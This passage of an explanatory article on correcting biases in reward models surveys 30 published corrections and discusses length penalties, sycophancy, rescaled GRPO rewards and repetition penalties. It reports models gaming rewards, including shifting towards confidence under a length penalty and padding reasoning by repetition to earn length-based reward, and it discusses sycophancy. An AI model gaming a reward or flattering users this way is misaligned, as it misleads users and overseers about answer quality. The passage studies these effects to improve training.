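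A model's average confidence could also stay the same while the model became more confident when it is wrong and less confident when it is right. Measuring AUROC, as the length-penalty experiment did, would reveal this.

Lamparth and colleagues recommend tracking at least length, confidence and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear), using best-of-N selection or a short training run. They also recommend testing with two starting models from different families. These tests are worthwhile because they can expose failures like that of the length correction in the best-of-N retests described earlier.

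The size of the rewards also matters, but tests of ranking accuracy don't measure it. Halving every reward doesn't change the rankings, but it has the same effect on training as doubling β. In the worked example, it would halve all the shifts. A correction that only shrank the rewards could therefore seem to remove part of a bias, when the model had learned less from the rewards overall. To rule this out, Lamparth and colleagues ask researchers to report the spread of the rewards before and after a correction.

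### Thirty published corrections

Lamparth and colleagues then checked 30 published works on correcting biases in reward models and preference training. None reported the evidence needed to certify that a correction had succeeded. Five show answer quality falling in at least one setting, though the evidence for two of these comes from the best-of-N retests. Twelve found that answer quality improved after training or selection, but didn't report what happened to a stated list of other cues. The remaining 13 didn't measure answer quality at that stage.

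None of the 30 measured how confident the resulting answers were, even though confidence is the cue that changed in the length-penalty experiment. The missing measurements don't show that substitution occurred, because a correction can work well even if its developers didn't check for side effects. Some of the 30 probably did work well.

The 12 with measured improvements deserve more credit than the survey gives them. Lamparth and colleagues say that harmful substitution is still consistent with their evidence, but their definition requires quality to fall, so a real improvement would rule it out. Their objection works only if the measured quality differs from the true quality, which could happen if an AI judge did the scoring and shared the reward model's preferences. If the improvements were real, it remains unclear whether they were clean or contaminated.

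For the five methods that reduced quality, it is usually impossible to tell substitution from overcorrection. Fein and colleagues' projection method is one of the five because it made one reward model's choices worse. They suggest that substitution may be why biases such as sycophancy resist this kind of correction, since cues in preference data are correlated with quality and with one another.

### Corrections without a visible side effect

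In the length-penalty experiment, sycophancy showed no statistically significant change, although there was some reason to expect one. Lamparth and colleagues also analysed 14,375 answers by eight models to posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they were in the wrong, using only posts where other users had blamed the poster. After adjustment for the model and the prompt, answers that sided with the poster were on average 124.5 characters shorter than those that did not (95% interval 108.9 to 140.0), so a length penalty could have favoured them.

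If shorter answers tend to side with the user, one might expect a length penalty to make models do so more often. Perhaps the effect was too small to detect with four seeds per setting. The relationship may also depend on how one measures sycophancy. When the researchers asked the same models for a simple verdict on who was at fault, siding with the poster had no reliable relationship with length. Either way, a correlation between two cues isn't enough to predict that correcting for one will push the trained model towards the other.

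Another method controlled length without apparently lowering quality. *Tackling Length Inflation Without Trade-offs* (2026) rescales the reward instead of subtracting a fixed amount per token. With ordinary GRPO, Qwen3-8B's average answer on Arena-Hard grew from 1,171 tokens to 2,343. With rescaling, it grew only to 1,178, while the model's score rose from 77.2 to 92.8. Answers got longer during training, then shorter once performance levelled off, so the model seems to have improved first and cut the excess later.

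This result is much better than the one with the fixed penalty, but the two aren't directly comparable. An Arena-Hard score comes from an AI judge, which may reward confidence or formatting, so the model could have moved towards one of those cues and still scored well. TriviaQA questions have known answers, so confidence alone can't raise a model's accuracy on them.

*Demystifying Long Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in LLMs* (2025) trained models to solve reasoning problems, so the reward did not rely on a judge's taste. It depended partly on the length of the model's reasoning. With enough training, the model began to lengthen its reasoning on hard questions by repeating itself instead of solving them. A penalty on repeated phrases shortened the reasoning and improved performance on the test tasks. The penalty worked best when it applied to the repeated tokens rather than the whole answer, presumably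 because this showed the model exactly what to avoid.

Penalising repetition may have worked better than penalising length because repeating a phrase adds nothing to an answer, while a penalty on every token also discourages caveats, explanations and working. If that is the reason, penalising padding specifically should do less harm than penalising length. Soumik's padded and truncated answers would be a good starting point for such a penalty.
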